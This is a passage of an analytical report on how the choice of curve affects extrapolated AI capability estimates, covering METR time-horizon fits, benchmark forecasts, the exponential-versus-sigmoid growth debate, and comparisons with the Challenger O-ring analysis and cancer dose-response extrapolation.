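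More data could in principle separate the curves, but it would take many tasks. Hamilton estimates that detecting a difference on easy tasks where failures are extremely rare would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, and easy tasks may not show how models fail on long ones. METR thinks the 99% horizon alone would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. A model with a success rate of exactly 99% would still fail only about three tasks per band. Faulty tasks would also have to make up far less than 1% of the total. If 2% were impossible to pass, the success rate could never exceed 98%, and every model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

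### How easy tasks change the estimate for hard ones

In March 2026 METR tested how much its results depend on the logistic curve. It tried eleven alternatives, including the Weibull, the Cauchy, several modified logistics, a monotone spline and a plain moving average. The estimates for Opus 4.6 differed most, because it was closest to the upper end of the task suite. Across reasonable choices of curve, its 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Most alternatives lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% horizon.

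The main reason is that models occasionally fail trivial tasks, for which the logistic curve predicts near-certain success. If the curve predicts a 99.9% chance of success and the model fails, that one failure reduces the likelihood about as much as ten failures in a row on tasks with a 50% chance. Maximum-likelihood fitting therefore flattens the whole curve, which makes such failures less improbable. A flatter curve reaches 80% at shorter tasks, and for a model whose 50% point is near the suite's longest tasks, it also reaches 50% at longer ones.

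METR showed that better results on short tasks can lower a model's 50% horizon. When it counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though results on tasks near 12 hours had not changed. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. By the horizon formula, β rises from about 0.6 to near 1, and the implied 99% horizon rises from about 20 seconds to several minutes. An evaluator who adds a few easy items to a proxy, or corrects mistakes in its existing easy items, could likewise move a clearing score at the other end of the scale.

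One of METR's alternatives accounts for failures on easy tasks by multiplying the logistic success rate by 0.995, which caps it at 99.5%. METR took the idea from research suggesting that people also fail trivial tasks once in every 100 or 200 attempts, but it did not choose the exact value carefully. The Cauchy curve handles these failures with thicker tails, and least-squares fits handle them by giving less weight to predictions near zero or one.

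The horizons also changed when METR corrected a mistake in the fitting. Until 3 March 2026, its program included a penalty on the square of the slope β, which made all the curves slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. For weak models, the penalty had usually made the 50% horizon too short. Statistical software often applies such penalties by default, and one that hardly matters near the data can move the clearing score a long way, so anyone fitting a logistic curve to a few anchors should check for one.

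### Curve choice compared with task choice

METR regards the choice of tasks as a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That is a factor of 13, compared with 1.5 for the choice of curve. METR obtains such intervals by repeatedly resampling tasks and attempts from its data and refitting the logistic curve, so they reflect which tasks happened to be in the suite but not the choice of curve.

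A few tasks can change the estimated horizon a lot. About 15% of the suite is public, and leaving those tasks out cut the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from removing RE-Bench, five long research tasks on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate.

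This ranking of the uncertainties applies to the 50% horizon. For the 99% horizon, the choice between two curves that fit about equally well changes the estimate by a factor of 20, according to Ord. A confidence interval based on one curve doesn't include that uncertainty. The main source of error can therefore differ between a safety decision with a threshold near 50% and one with a threshold near 1%, even when both use the same dataset.

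Errors in the task lengths complicate the comparison of curves. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take between about a third of and three times the task's true length. When nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length, and 80% of those estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The recorded lengths of the longest tasks are probably too high on average, which makes the best models' 50% horizons too long.

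To see how much this matters, METR added artificial noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extended the trend backward to zero noise. The table gives the results for Opus 4.6. The uncorrected values are approximate because they were calculated from the percentage changes METR published.

| Curve | 50% horizon before | 50% horizon after | 80% horizon before | 80% horizon after |
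|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 70 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Logistic with ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 77 minutes | 85 minutes |
| Logistic with common slope | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 96 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 68 minutes | 74 minutes |

Before the correction, the longest 50% horizon in the table is 43% above the shortest. Afterwards the difference is about 15%, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from errors on the horizontal axis. But the correction is itself an extrapolation, because METR had no data with less noise than the original and assumed that the horizon changes exponentially with the amount of noise. METR warns that the true reduction in the 50% horizon could be anywhere from nothing to 60%.

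*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a later reanalysis by a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons, which widened their confidence intervals by 14%. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time of the horizon over successive models changed by less than 10% in every variation, as expected if the error stretches all task lengths by a similar factor. That stability helps someone studying the trend, but the date at which models reach a fixed capability threshold also depends on the level of the horizon.

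### One shape for all models

METR also compared the curves by cross-validation, leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time. The best predictor was a logistic curve with the same β for every AI model, so that only h differed between models. Most of the other logistic versions, the Weibull and one of the non-parametric methods did about as well.

METR reached the common slope by pulling the models' separate slopes toward their average. Predictions kept improving as it pulled harder, so it gave every model the same slope. The true slopes may still differ, but METR has too little data on each model to estimate them accurately, and it gains more from pooling the models than it loses by ignoring their differences.

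Pooling also makes it possible to estimate a more flexible shape. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI models. Using a suite of 12 measures of predictive error, they confirmed that the common slope beats separate slopes on all but one. They then kept the logit link and the common slope, but replaced the logarithm of task length with a monotone spline that all the models share:

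ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − βf(log₂ t)

Here α is the AI model's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty for an AI. METR had already tried a separate spline for each model, but this did not improve on the common-slope logistic. The shared spline did better on every measure, as did a more elaborate version that lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

The fitted f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. In the terms used for proxy evaluations, Nguyen and Fithian kept the same link and changed only the scale, which shifted even crossing points well inside the range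 of the data.

Their version for tasks of varying difficulty also corrects the ordinary logistic fit's assumption that repeated attempts at a task are independent. Under that assumption, a model would be expected to succeed every time or fail every time on about 60% of tasks, but in the data it did so on 83%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the same task again therefore adds much less information than running a new one. This pattern also matters for safety decisions, because a 50% success rate might mean that half of all attempts at a particular attack succeed, or that half of the possible attacks almost always succeed. An attacker who can choose the attack would be far more dangerous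 in the second case.

For the strongest AI models, the common-slope logistic and both of Nguyen and Fithian's curves nearly coincide over the observed tasks. The improvement came mostly from models in the middle of the range, which had many tasks on either side of the 50% point, so it helps little with the model most likely to need extrapolation. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, and since May 2026 METR's tracker has warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian see no a priori reason for difficulty to keep rising linearly with the logarithm of time, and they draw one possible continuation in which the curve changes shape again for tasks longer than a day.

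In November 2026, METR extended the range of task lengths with new measurements in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. Longer tasks can replace some of the extrapolation with measurement if their lengths are accurate enough. However, the models did worse when a task needed judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, for example, its staff found none of them useful. If long tasks need more judgment than short ones, a curve fitted to well-defined software problems could overestimate success on long projects even if its link function is correct.

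## How extrapolated benchmark scores compared with later results

To check an extrapolated outcome rate, an evaluator would need another expensive anchor study, this time of a stronger model. Benchmarks are much cheaper, so researchers have often fitted a curve to weaker models, or to one model early in its training, and compared the forecast with what stronger models scored. In these tests, benchmark accuracy replaces the outcome rate, and an input such as release date or training compute (the number of calculations that training takes) replaces the proxy score. Because the forecasts are of benchmark accuracy, not harm, the tests show only how a choice of curve behaves under extrapolation.

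### Forecasts from training compute

Krajewski and colleagues fitted curves to language models whose training took between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ calculations. They then predicted how larger models, with up to 6.7 times as much compute, would score on 12 benchmarks. Their preferred curve is

−ln Q = A/C^α

where Q is the accuracy, corrected for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and C is the compute. They call it a power law, but taking logarithms again gives

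ln(−ln Q) = ln A − α ln C

which is the log-log curve with the logarithm of compute as x. Its rival was a "broken" power law, which has six adjustable numbers instead of two and can change slope at one point. The average error was 2.0 percentage points for the power law and 2.5 for the broken one, and each did better on six of the 12 benchmarks. Both did worst on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where they missed by 5.6 and 8.1 points.

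A separate comparison included two-stage forecasts. These first use compute to predict the probability a model assigns to the right answer, then convert that probability into accuracy using either a straight line or a logistic curve with its own floor and ceiling. The table gives errors in percentage points, as root-mean-square error for the smaller models and mean absolute error for the larger ones.

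| Curve | Error on the smaller models | Error on the larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Broken power law | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Two-stage, straight line | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| Two-stage, logistic | 1.7 | 4.7 |

The broken power law fitted the smaller models better than the plain one but predicted the larger models worse. The logistic likewise fitted better than the straight line but predicted worse, although its predictions were slightly more accurate when errors were measured relative to the score. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the poor two-stage forecasts to errors from the first stage compounding in the second.

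Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, extrapolated further using OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers also publish copies saved during training. From copies up to training step 80,000, they predicted its accuracy at step 1.4 million, after about 18 times as much compute. One method fitted a sigmoid to the logarithm of the number of steps. Another fitted an exponential to the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text. Their own method measures how well the model predicts the next word of an expert-written solution and extrapolates with a power law.

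| Benchmark | Sigmoid in log steps | Exponential in loss | Power law in expert-solution measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10.5 | 9.4 | 0.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 12.9 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| ARC Easy | 3.6 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.0 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| Average of all ten | 5.5 | 5.9 | 2.4 |

These errors are also in percentage points. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible ending to a short passage, all three curves explained more than 90% of the variance in the early copies. An analyst could not have told from that fit that two of them would miss the final score by about ten points.

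But the methods differ in their input as well as their curve, so the table doesn't show that a power law is a better shape than a sigmoid. Patel and colleagues credit the input, which is specific to each benchmark, unlike loss and compute. Each error also comes from one forecast for one model, so the sigmoid's perfect result on OpenBookQA may be luck.

### Forecasts published before the results

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made forecasts that nobody could check at the time. To choose a method, they first took 38 models from a public leaderboard, sorted them by release date into four groups, and repeatedly used the earlier groups to predict how well the best models in the next group would perform. The last step of every method was a sigmoid running from 0 to 100%, but the earlier steps differed.

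| Route to the benchmark score | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Release date, then general capability score | 8.2 |
| Release date, then Elo rating | 9.5 |
| Compute, then general capability score | 10.5 |
| Compute directly | 11.9 |
| Release date directly | 12.5 |
| Compute, then Elo rating | 19.7 |

The general capability score is a weighted combination of benchmark results, and the Elo rating is based on which of two models' answers people prefer. The choice of input changed the error by a factor of more than two, even when the final step used the same family of curves. Some test periods were only two months long, so Pimpale and colleagues warn that they have little evidence about longer forecasts.

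They then used release date and Elo rating to forecast scores for January 2026 on three tests of AI agents. SWE-bench Verified uses real software bugs, Cybench uses hacking challenges, and RE-Bench uses machine-learning research problems. A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches human experts. Epoch AI later compiled the best scores from the end of 2025, along with the median forecasts from a survey of 421 people.

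| Benchmark | Sigmoid forecast | Survey median | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The sigmoid was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. All three forecasts used the same straight line from release date to Elo rating, so an error in that line would have made them all too high or all too low. At least one of the later steps, from rating to score, must also have been wrong.

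Part of the error may come from differences in testing. The forecasts for the first two benchmarks assumed the best publicly known software tools and prompts, while the RE-Bench forecast used runs with little such tuning. The later RE-Bench score also covers only five of the seven tasks. Nearly all the models in the fit predated systems that spend extra computation on reasoning before they answer. Pimpale and colleagues named this as a reason progress might be faster than they forecast.

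Their 95% interval for reaching a score of 1 on RE-Bench ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which includes the actual date but rules out very little. Their interval for reaching 90% on Cybench began in April 2026, which may have been too late. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a perfect score on the 35 challenges that Anthropic ran, so it would score at least 87.5% on the full set of 40 and may already have reached 90%.

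Like the fitted sigmoid, other forecasts overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. Some survey respondents forecast scores close to 90%, arguing that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of the S-curve. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* reports that a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best score turned out to be 74.5%. An analyst can't use an S-curve to predict when progress will slow without also knowing the ceiling. Pimpale and colleagues assumed a ceiling of 100%, but Epoch AI found that all the models it had tested had together solved only 87% of the problems.

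### Sigmoid or exponential growth over time

The best-known dispute about extrapolation in AI is over the growth of METR's 50% time horizon. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, which makes the horizon itself grow exponentially. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 leading models instead:

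h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here h is the horizon, d is the release date, and γ is a ceiling that has to be estimated from the data because a horizon has no natural maximum. The fitted curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was on 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

That comparison unfairly favours the sigmoid, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the sigmoid's parameters to minimise errors in the horizon, while METR minimised errors in its logarithm. The sigmoid also has three adjustable parameters, while METR's curve has two. Errors in the raw horizon come mostly from the newest models, whose horizons are longest. Lee gives horizons of about four minutes for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5. A 10% error for GPT-5 is 18 minutes, which gives a squared error of 324, while a curve that put GPT-4's horizon at zero would have a squared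 error of only 16 for that model.

Models released since then have exceeded the sigmoid's ceiling, which was about six hours at most. A sigmoid is at half its ceiling at its inflection point. This one's inflection point came two months before the release of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about three hours, so the curve must have been below three hours at that point. Claude Opus 4.6, released less than three months after the newest model in the fit, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. METR's 95% interval for that estimate starts at 5 hours, so it isn't conclusive alone, but by May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had reached about 16 hours.

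METR's original exponential trend was also too low. If the time horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's three hours, as that trend implied, it would have reached about 5.4 hours by February 2026 and 6.6 hours by April, when Anthropic published the Mythos Preview system card. Even doubling about every four months would have given only 8.5 and 12 hours. The newer horizon estimates are very uncertain, but the evidence up to spring 2026 favours faster growth over a plateau.

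Ge and colleagues also proposed a more complex curve, in which a model's horizon depends on its basic abilities multiplied by a factor for its reasoning, and each follows a separate sigmoid. The inflection points are in November 2024 for basic abilities and June 2026 for reasoning. This curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. The horizons from spring 2026 were therefore above both curves, but they are too early to show whether the plateau is real.

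The two-part curve is based on the argument that capability may grow steadily with no sign of a coming plateau. Suppose progress is a product of several technologies, each with its own sigmoid. A technology far below its inflection point multiplies capability by a constant factor each month, while one far above it adds almost no further growth. New technologies can keep the total rising for years, until no more arrive. Ge and colleagues prove this pattern for a simplified version in which all the technologies are present from the start, so the growth rate can only fall as they mature. But METR's doubling time became shorter, which means growth sped up. The version that Ge and colleagues fitted to data can produce such an acceleration because reasoning enters late.

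*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* presents the plateau as a plausible alternative but says exponential growth may continue. A later version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, though its abstract still says the paper does not make a rigorous forecast.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis, compared four shapes for the growth of ability over time, using data up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. A straight line in this analysis means exponential growth in the horizon. All four shapes fitted the data about equally well, but they gave very different dates for reaching a horizon of one month of human work.

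| Growth in ability | Average date for a one-month horizon |
|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 |
| Power law | January 2028 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 |
| Levelling off | Almost never |

A METR researcher replied in the comments that the data go back to 2019 and that a straight line or a slightly faster power law would probably fit the whole period best. After the older models were added, the reanalysis still showed little difference in fit between the curves, but the data now had a visible kink that no single smooth curve fit well.

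In newer evidence from inside Anthropic, METR found that a benchmark index the company uses had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months, but said it was not confident about that. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi notes that the public models alone could still show a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace, and the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

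METR's findings are evidence against a plateau in the months after July 2026, when the two-part curve flattens. But the index differs from the horizon that Ge and colleagues fitted, and it may exaggerate the real improvement because its tasks are easy to verify. METR also thinks growth may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. Outsiders can't examine much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

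Sceptics also question what the exponential measures. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar and that nobody knows whether the trend will continue. Growth can look different at a higher success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model set a record at 50% success, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real research work is much messier than METR's tasks. He cites internal OpenAI data in which the 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If he is right, an exponential could fit the benchmark well but overestimate what models can do at work.

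### Why some forecasts did better

How far each extrapolation went beyond the data explains some of these results. The models Krajewski and colleagues used for fitting covered a 2,000-fold range of compute. The longest extrapolation, a factor of 6.7, was only a quarter of that range on a logarithmic scale. In the invented example, the new model lies beyond the strongest anchor by 1.4 times the range the anchors cover. The power law's good results are therefore weak evidence that such a long extrapolation would be accurate.

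Extrapolating only a short distance doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. Ge and colleagues fitted a simple sigmoid to almost seven years of models, and within three months it was too low by a factor of about two. They had to estimate its ceiling from models that were mostly well below it. Krajewski and colleagues fixed the ceiling of their power law at 100%, which may be slightly too high for a test with faulty questions but can't be wrong by a factor of two.

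Forecasts also need data from models that have begun to succeed. Krajewski and colleagues found that, even after they excluded near-chance models from the fit, extrapolation became reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differed between benchmarks. When they trained models on web text alone, accuracy on code and mathematics stayed near chance, so there was no trend to extrapolate, although scores on many general-knowledge tests still improved smoothly.

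Regular trends may be the exception. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed published data on how benchmark performance changes with a model's loss. Only 39% of the cases came close to a straight line after a suitable transformation, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. Some of the other 61% might still be predictable, because they might follow a different smooth curve. But *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes tasks on which performance jumps suddenly, gets worse as models grow, or falls and then recovers. A better metric removes some of these irregularities but not all. Any curve that assumes a steady rise is wrong for a task where performance falls at any stage, whatever the curve's link function.

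It also matters whether the analyst chose the curve before seeing the result. Krajewski and colleagues noticed the power-law pattern while exploring their data, so the larger models may have influenced the choice even though the final fit left them out. Ge and colleagues fitted and compared all their curves on the same 15 models. Pimpale and colleagues chose their method on older models and published their forecasts about a year before the target date. Their errors of 6 and 16 points are much larger than the power law's average error of two points, but their task was harder because the models came from many companies and the test software changed.

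Patel and colleagues chose their input without using the final result. For each benchmark, they fitted 80 candidate measures to the first half of the early copies and kept the one that best predicted the second half. They then forecast the result at the end of training. An evaluator could choose a link function in the same way, but the result may depend on where the evaluator divides the data, which Patel and colleagues did not test systematically.

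## Extrapolated safety decisions in spaceflight and toxicology

Engineers and regulators based safety decisions on extrapolated curves long before anyone tested AI models for dangerous capabilities. The forecast temperature for the space shuttle Challenger's launch in January 1986 was far below that of any earlier flight. Toxicologists also have to extrapolate when they study chemicals that may cause cancer, because they test animals at high doses and need to know the risk at much lower ones.

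### The O-ring data

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its seven crew members. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the joint's rubber O-ring did not seal properly in the cold. The temperature at launch was 31°F (about −1°C). On the 23 earlier flights with data, it had been between 53°F and 81°F. The launch was therefore 22°F below a range only 28°F wide.

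*Case study*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, describes a three-hour teleconference between NASA and Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, on the night before the Challenger launch. Thiokol's vice president of engineering recommended not launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature in the data, so he was in effect refusing to extrapolate. A NASA manager replied that the data were inconclusive, and the vice president gave way under pressure.

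The engineers had plotted only the flights with O-ring trouble. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later printed the plot with and without the trouble-free flights. The next table groups the full data from Simonoff's *The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger* (1999). Each flight had six O-rings of the relevant type.

| Temperature | Flights | O-rings | Damaged |
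|---|---|---|---|
| 53°F | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 57–63°F | 3 | 18 | 3 |
| 66–69°F | 6 | 36 | 0 |
| 70–75°F | 8 | 48 | 4 |
| 76–81°F | 5 | 30 | 0 |

All four launches below 65°F had ring damage, compared with only three of the 19 warmer ones. Temperature seems to make no difference if you leave out the 16 flights without damage, because the coldest and the warmest of the remaining seven each had two damaged rings.

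Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) fitted a logistic curve to these data. If p is the chance that a ring suffers damage and t is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, the fit is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156t

At 53°F this gives 26%. At 31°F the log-odds are 1.50, which gives 82%. The standard error of the log-odds at 31°F is about 1.9, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 9% to more than 99%, even if the logistic curve is correct.

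The course notes *Week 10 Lab* list several checks that Dalal and colleagues made on the curve. They dropped a second variable, the pressure used in leak tests, because it hardly improved the fit. Adding the square of the temperature made no significant difference either. They also refitted the curve with each flight removed in turn, and again with each flight counted only once, in case rings on the same flight tend to fail together. Simonoff applied three standard goodness-of-fit tests, with p-values between 0.22 and 0.61, and none gave a reason to doubt the logistic curve.

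Since a damaged ring did not usually cause a disaster, Dalal and colleagues also estimated the chance of a catastrophic joint failure. They estimated at least 13% at 31°F, and about 2% if NASA had postponed the launch until it was 60°F.

### The same launch decision under every link

Lavine (1991) objected that the logistic curve made the prediction at 31°F look more certain than it was, since other links gave different estimates there. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, responded to the objection by comparing six models. He gave them equal probability, then updated those probabilities using the flight data. He counted only erosion, in which hot gas burns the ring, and so left out the two damaged rings at 75°F, where gas had only blown past the seal. His logistic prediction is therefore higher than 82%.

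| Model | Average prediction at 31°F | Probability given the data |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log | 97% | 28% |
| Logistic | 90% | 29% |
| Probit | 85% | 30% |
| Logistic with leak-test pressure | 88% | 6% |
| Logistic with squared temperature | 54% | 6% |
| No effect of temperature | 5% | 0.5% |

Except for the last model's, the curves nearly coincide between 53°F and 81°F. The data almost rule out the idea that temperature had no effect, which some people involved in the launch decision had favoured. But they barely change the relative probabilities of the three basic links. Results from 138 O-rings could not distinguish the probit from the complementary log-log, although the chance of a ring escaping damage at 31°F is 15% under one and 3% under the other.

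Draper averaged over all six models and got a 90% interval from 33% to 100%, compared with 50% to 100% for the logistic analysis by Dalal and colleagues. In his comparison, the logistic analysis implies as much knowledge as testing about three O-rings at 31°F would give, while the average over the six models implies as much as testing about one.

Here too, a straight line is more permissive than the three S-shaped links. Fitted by least squares to all nine cases of damage, it gives 6.5% at the average temperature of 69.6°F and rises by 0.79 percentage points per degree of cooling. At 31°F it predicts 6.5 + 38.6 × 0.79 = 37%, less than half the logistic figure. It also predicts negative damage rates above 78°F.

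Lavine dropped the link function altogether. He assumed little more than that the rings fail independently and that cold never makes them safer. The properties of rubber give good reason for the second assumption. On the coldest flight, at 53°F, two of the six rings had damage, so the estimated damage rate at 31°F could be anything from one-third to 100%. The one-third comes from only six rings, so the true rate at 53°F could have been much lower.

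Still, a damage rate of one-third would have been reason enough to wait, and the more complicated models strengthened the case for waiting. NASA needed to know whether the risk was unacceptably high, and the assumption that risk rises with cold provides a lower bound. A developer who wants to release an AI model needs an upper bound, which the same kind of assumption doesn't provide for a model stronger than all the anchors. In the invented example, it implies only that the new model's outcome rate is between 20% and 100%.

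The choice of curve would have mattered more if NASA had asked which temperatures were safe. Suppose it had tolerated a 1% chance of damage per ring. The logistic curve falls to 1% at 83.7°F, warmer than any earlier launch, so no temperature in the record would have been acceptable. The straight line reaches 1% at 76.5°F, where the logistic curve still predicts 2.3%.

The prediction at 31°F also depends on what counts as damage. *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* fits the logistic curve to two textbooks' versions of the data, which apparently count slightly different things. The curve predicts 82% at 31°F from one version and 99% from the other. Simonoff got 96% instead of 82% after leaving out the unusual flight at 75°F, so a single warm flight can move the prediction for a freezing day by 14 percentage points. AI evaluators also have to define what they count, for example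 by deciding whether a participant who finishes most of a laboratory protocol has succeeded.

Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data*, argue that logistic regression and similar models are inherently unsuited to forecasts outside the data. They wanted to base the extrapolation on engineering knowledge, so they asked for expert judgment about how strongly temperature affects the rings. Their model gives a separate probability of damage for each assumed strength, and the decision-maker can choose one of these probabilities or a lower bound. This makes the crucial assumption explicit, but the answer is only as good as the experts' judgment of temperature's effect. Fygenson (2008), in *Modeling and Predicting Extrapolated Probabilities with Outlooks*, instead ranked link functions by how pessimistic they are, because data can't show what happens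 beyond their range.

### Cancer risk below the tested doses

Toxicologists usually have to extrapolate much further than NASA did. A common target is the "virtually safe dose", at which a lifetime of exposure causes one extra case of cancer among a million people. Researchers would need about three million animals to have a 95% chance of seeing even one tumour caused by the chemical at that dose, so they give much higher doses to small groups of animals and fit a curve.

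*Critical Evaluation of Evidence Concerning the Empirical Form of Dose-Response Relationships* (Idahosa-Taylor, 2012), a report for the UK's Food Standards Agency, reviews the main curves. The table gives them in their simplest form, which leaves out tumours that occur in unexposed animals, and adds the Weibull and log-logistic curves.

| Curve | Risk at dose d | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| One-hit | 1 − exp(−λd) | One hit on a cell can cause cancer, and hits are proportional to dose |
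| Multistage | 1 − exp(−(λ₁d + λ₂d² + …)) | A cell must pass through several stages, and the chemical speeds them up |
| Weibull | 1 − exp(−λdᵏ) | The expected number of hits grows as a power of the dose |
| Log-logistic | 1/(1 + exp(−(a + b ln d))) | Animals' tolerances, on a log scale, follow a logistic distribution |
| Log-probit | Φ(a + b ln d) | Animals' tolerances, on a log scale, follow a bell curve |

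Every curve except the multistage one uses a link described earlier, with the logarithm of dose in place of the proxy score. Hamilton and Ord fitted the Weibull and one-hit curves to AI task lengths, with failure in place of cancer. In the multistage curve, the coefficients λ₁, λ₂ and so on cannot be negative.

A hypothetical experiment shows how far these curves can diverge. In it, researchers find tumours in none of 40 unexposed animals, 4 of 40 (10%) given a daily dose of 50 mg per kg of body weight, and 10 of 40 (25%) given 100 mg per kg. Four of the curves have two adjustable numbers (if the multistage curve has two terms), so they can fit the 10% and 25% rates exactly. The one-hit curve has only one, and its best fit gives 12% and 23%, well within sampling error.

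| Curve | Extra cancers per million at 1 mg/kg | Dose for one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| One-hit | 2,600 | 0.00038 mg/kg |
| Multistage | 1,350 | 0.00075 mg/kg |
| Weibull | 360 | 0.017 mg/kg |
| Log-logistic | 230 | 0.033 mg/kg |
| Log-probit | 1.3 | 0.95 mg/kg |

The highest virtually safe dose is about 2,500 times the lowest. At low doses, the one-hit and multistage risks are nearly proportional to the dose, so reducing the risk a thousandfold requires a dose about a thousand times lower. The Weibull risk is proportional to the dose raised to the power 1.45, and the log-logistic risk to the dose raised to the power 1.58. As the dose approaches zero, the log-probit risk eventually falls faster than any power of the dose.

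The same disagreement can arise with data from real experiments. A committee of the US National Academies examined animal data on chlordane, a pesticide, and benzo[a]pyrene, a component of soot. Both datasets were consistent with no extra cancer risk at the lowest dose tested, but also with an extra risk of 2% to 6%. The committee used the chlordane data to show that curves that fit the data at the tested doses can give widely different risks at lower doses.

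The committee had hoped to make more progress with a biological model in which cells turn cancerous in two stages. Such a model can use separate measurements of how fast cells divide and die, but the analyst still has to assume how each rate changes with dose, and fitting the model to tumour counts does not determine this at low doses. The shape of the curve can therefore remain uncertain even if the mechanism is correct. To reduce this uncertainty, the committee wanted direct measurements of how small doses affect cells.

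Few experiments directly test the shape of the dose-response curve at low doses. Idahosa-Taylor searched the medical literature and found thousands of papers, but only 17 were relevant, and these covered ten cancer-causing chemicals.

Mantel and Bryan proposed an early, deliberately cautious response, which was to extrapolate along a log-probit curve with its slope fixed at one standard deviation for every tenfold change in dose. They had noticed that real slopes were generally steeper, so their curve would fall towards zero more slowly than a curve fitted to the data. They also started from an upper confidence limit on the observed risk.

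In the hypothetical experiment, the fitted log-probit slope is 2.0 per tenfold change in dose. If the slope is 1 instead, and the curve starts from 10% at 50 mg/kg, the virtually safe dose falls from 0.95 to 0.017 mg/kg. This is more than 50 times lower, but still far higher than the dose from the one-hit curve. Critics complained that the method often gave higher risks than other methods, and that no known mechanism of cancer leads to such a curve. But it could also give lower risks, as the comparison with the one-hit curve shows.

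### Starting from a dose inside the data

Before regulators relied on curves, the US Delaney Clause of 1958 banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. Agencies later allowed exceptions where the estimated risk was low enough, but they still needed a way to estimate that risk without choosing among curves whose estimates differ a thousandfold.

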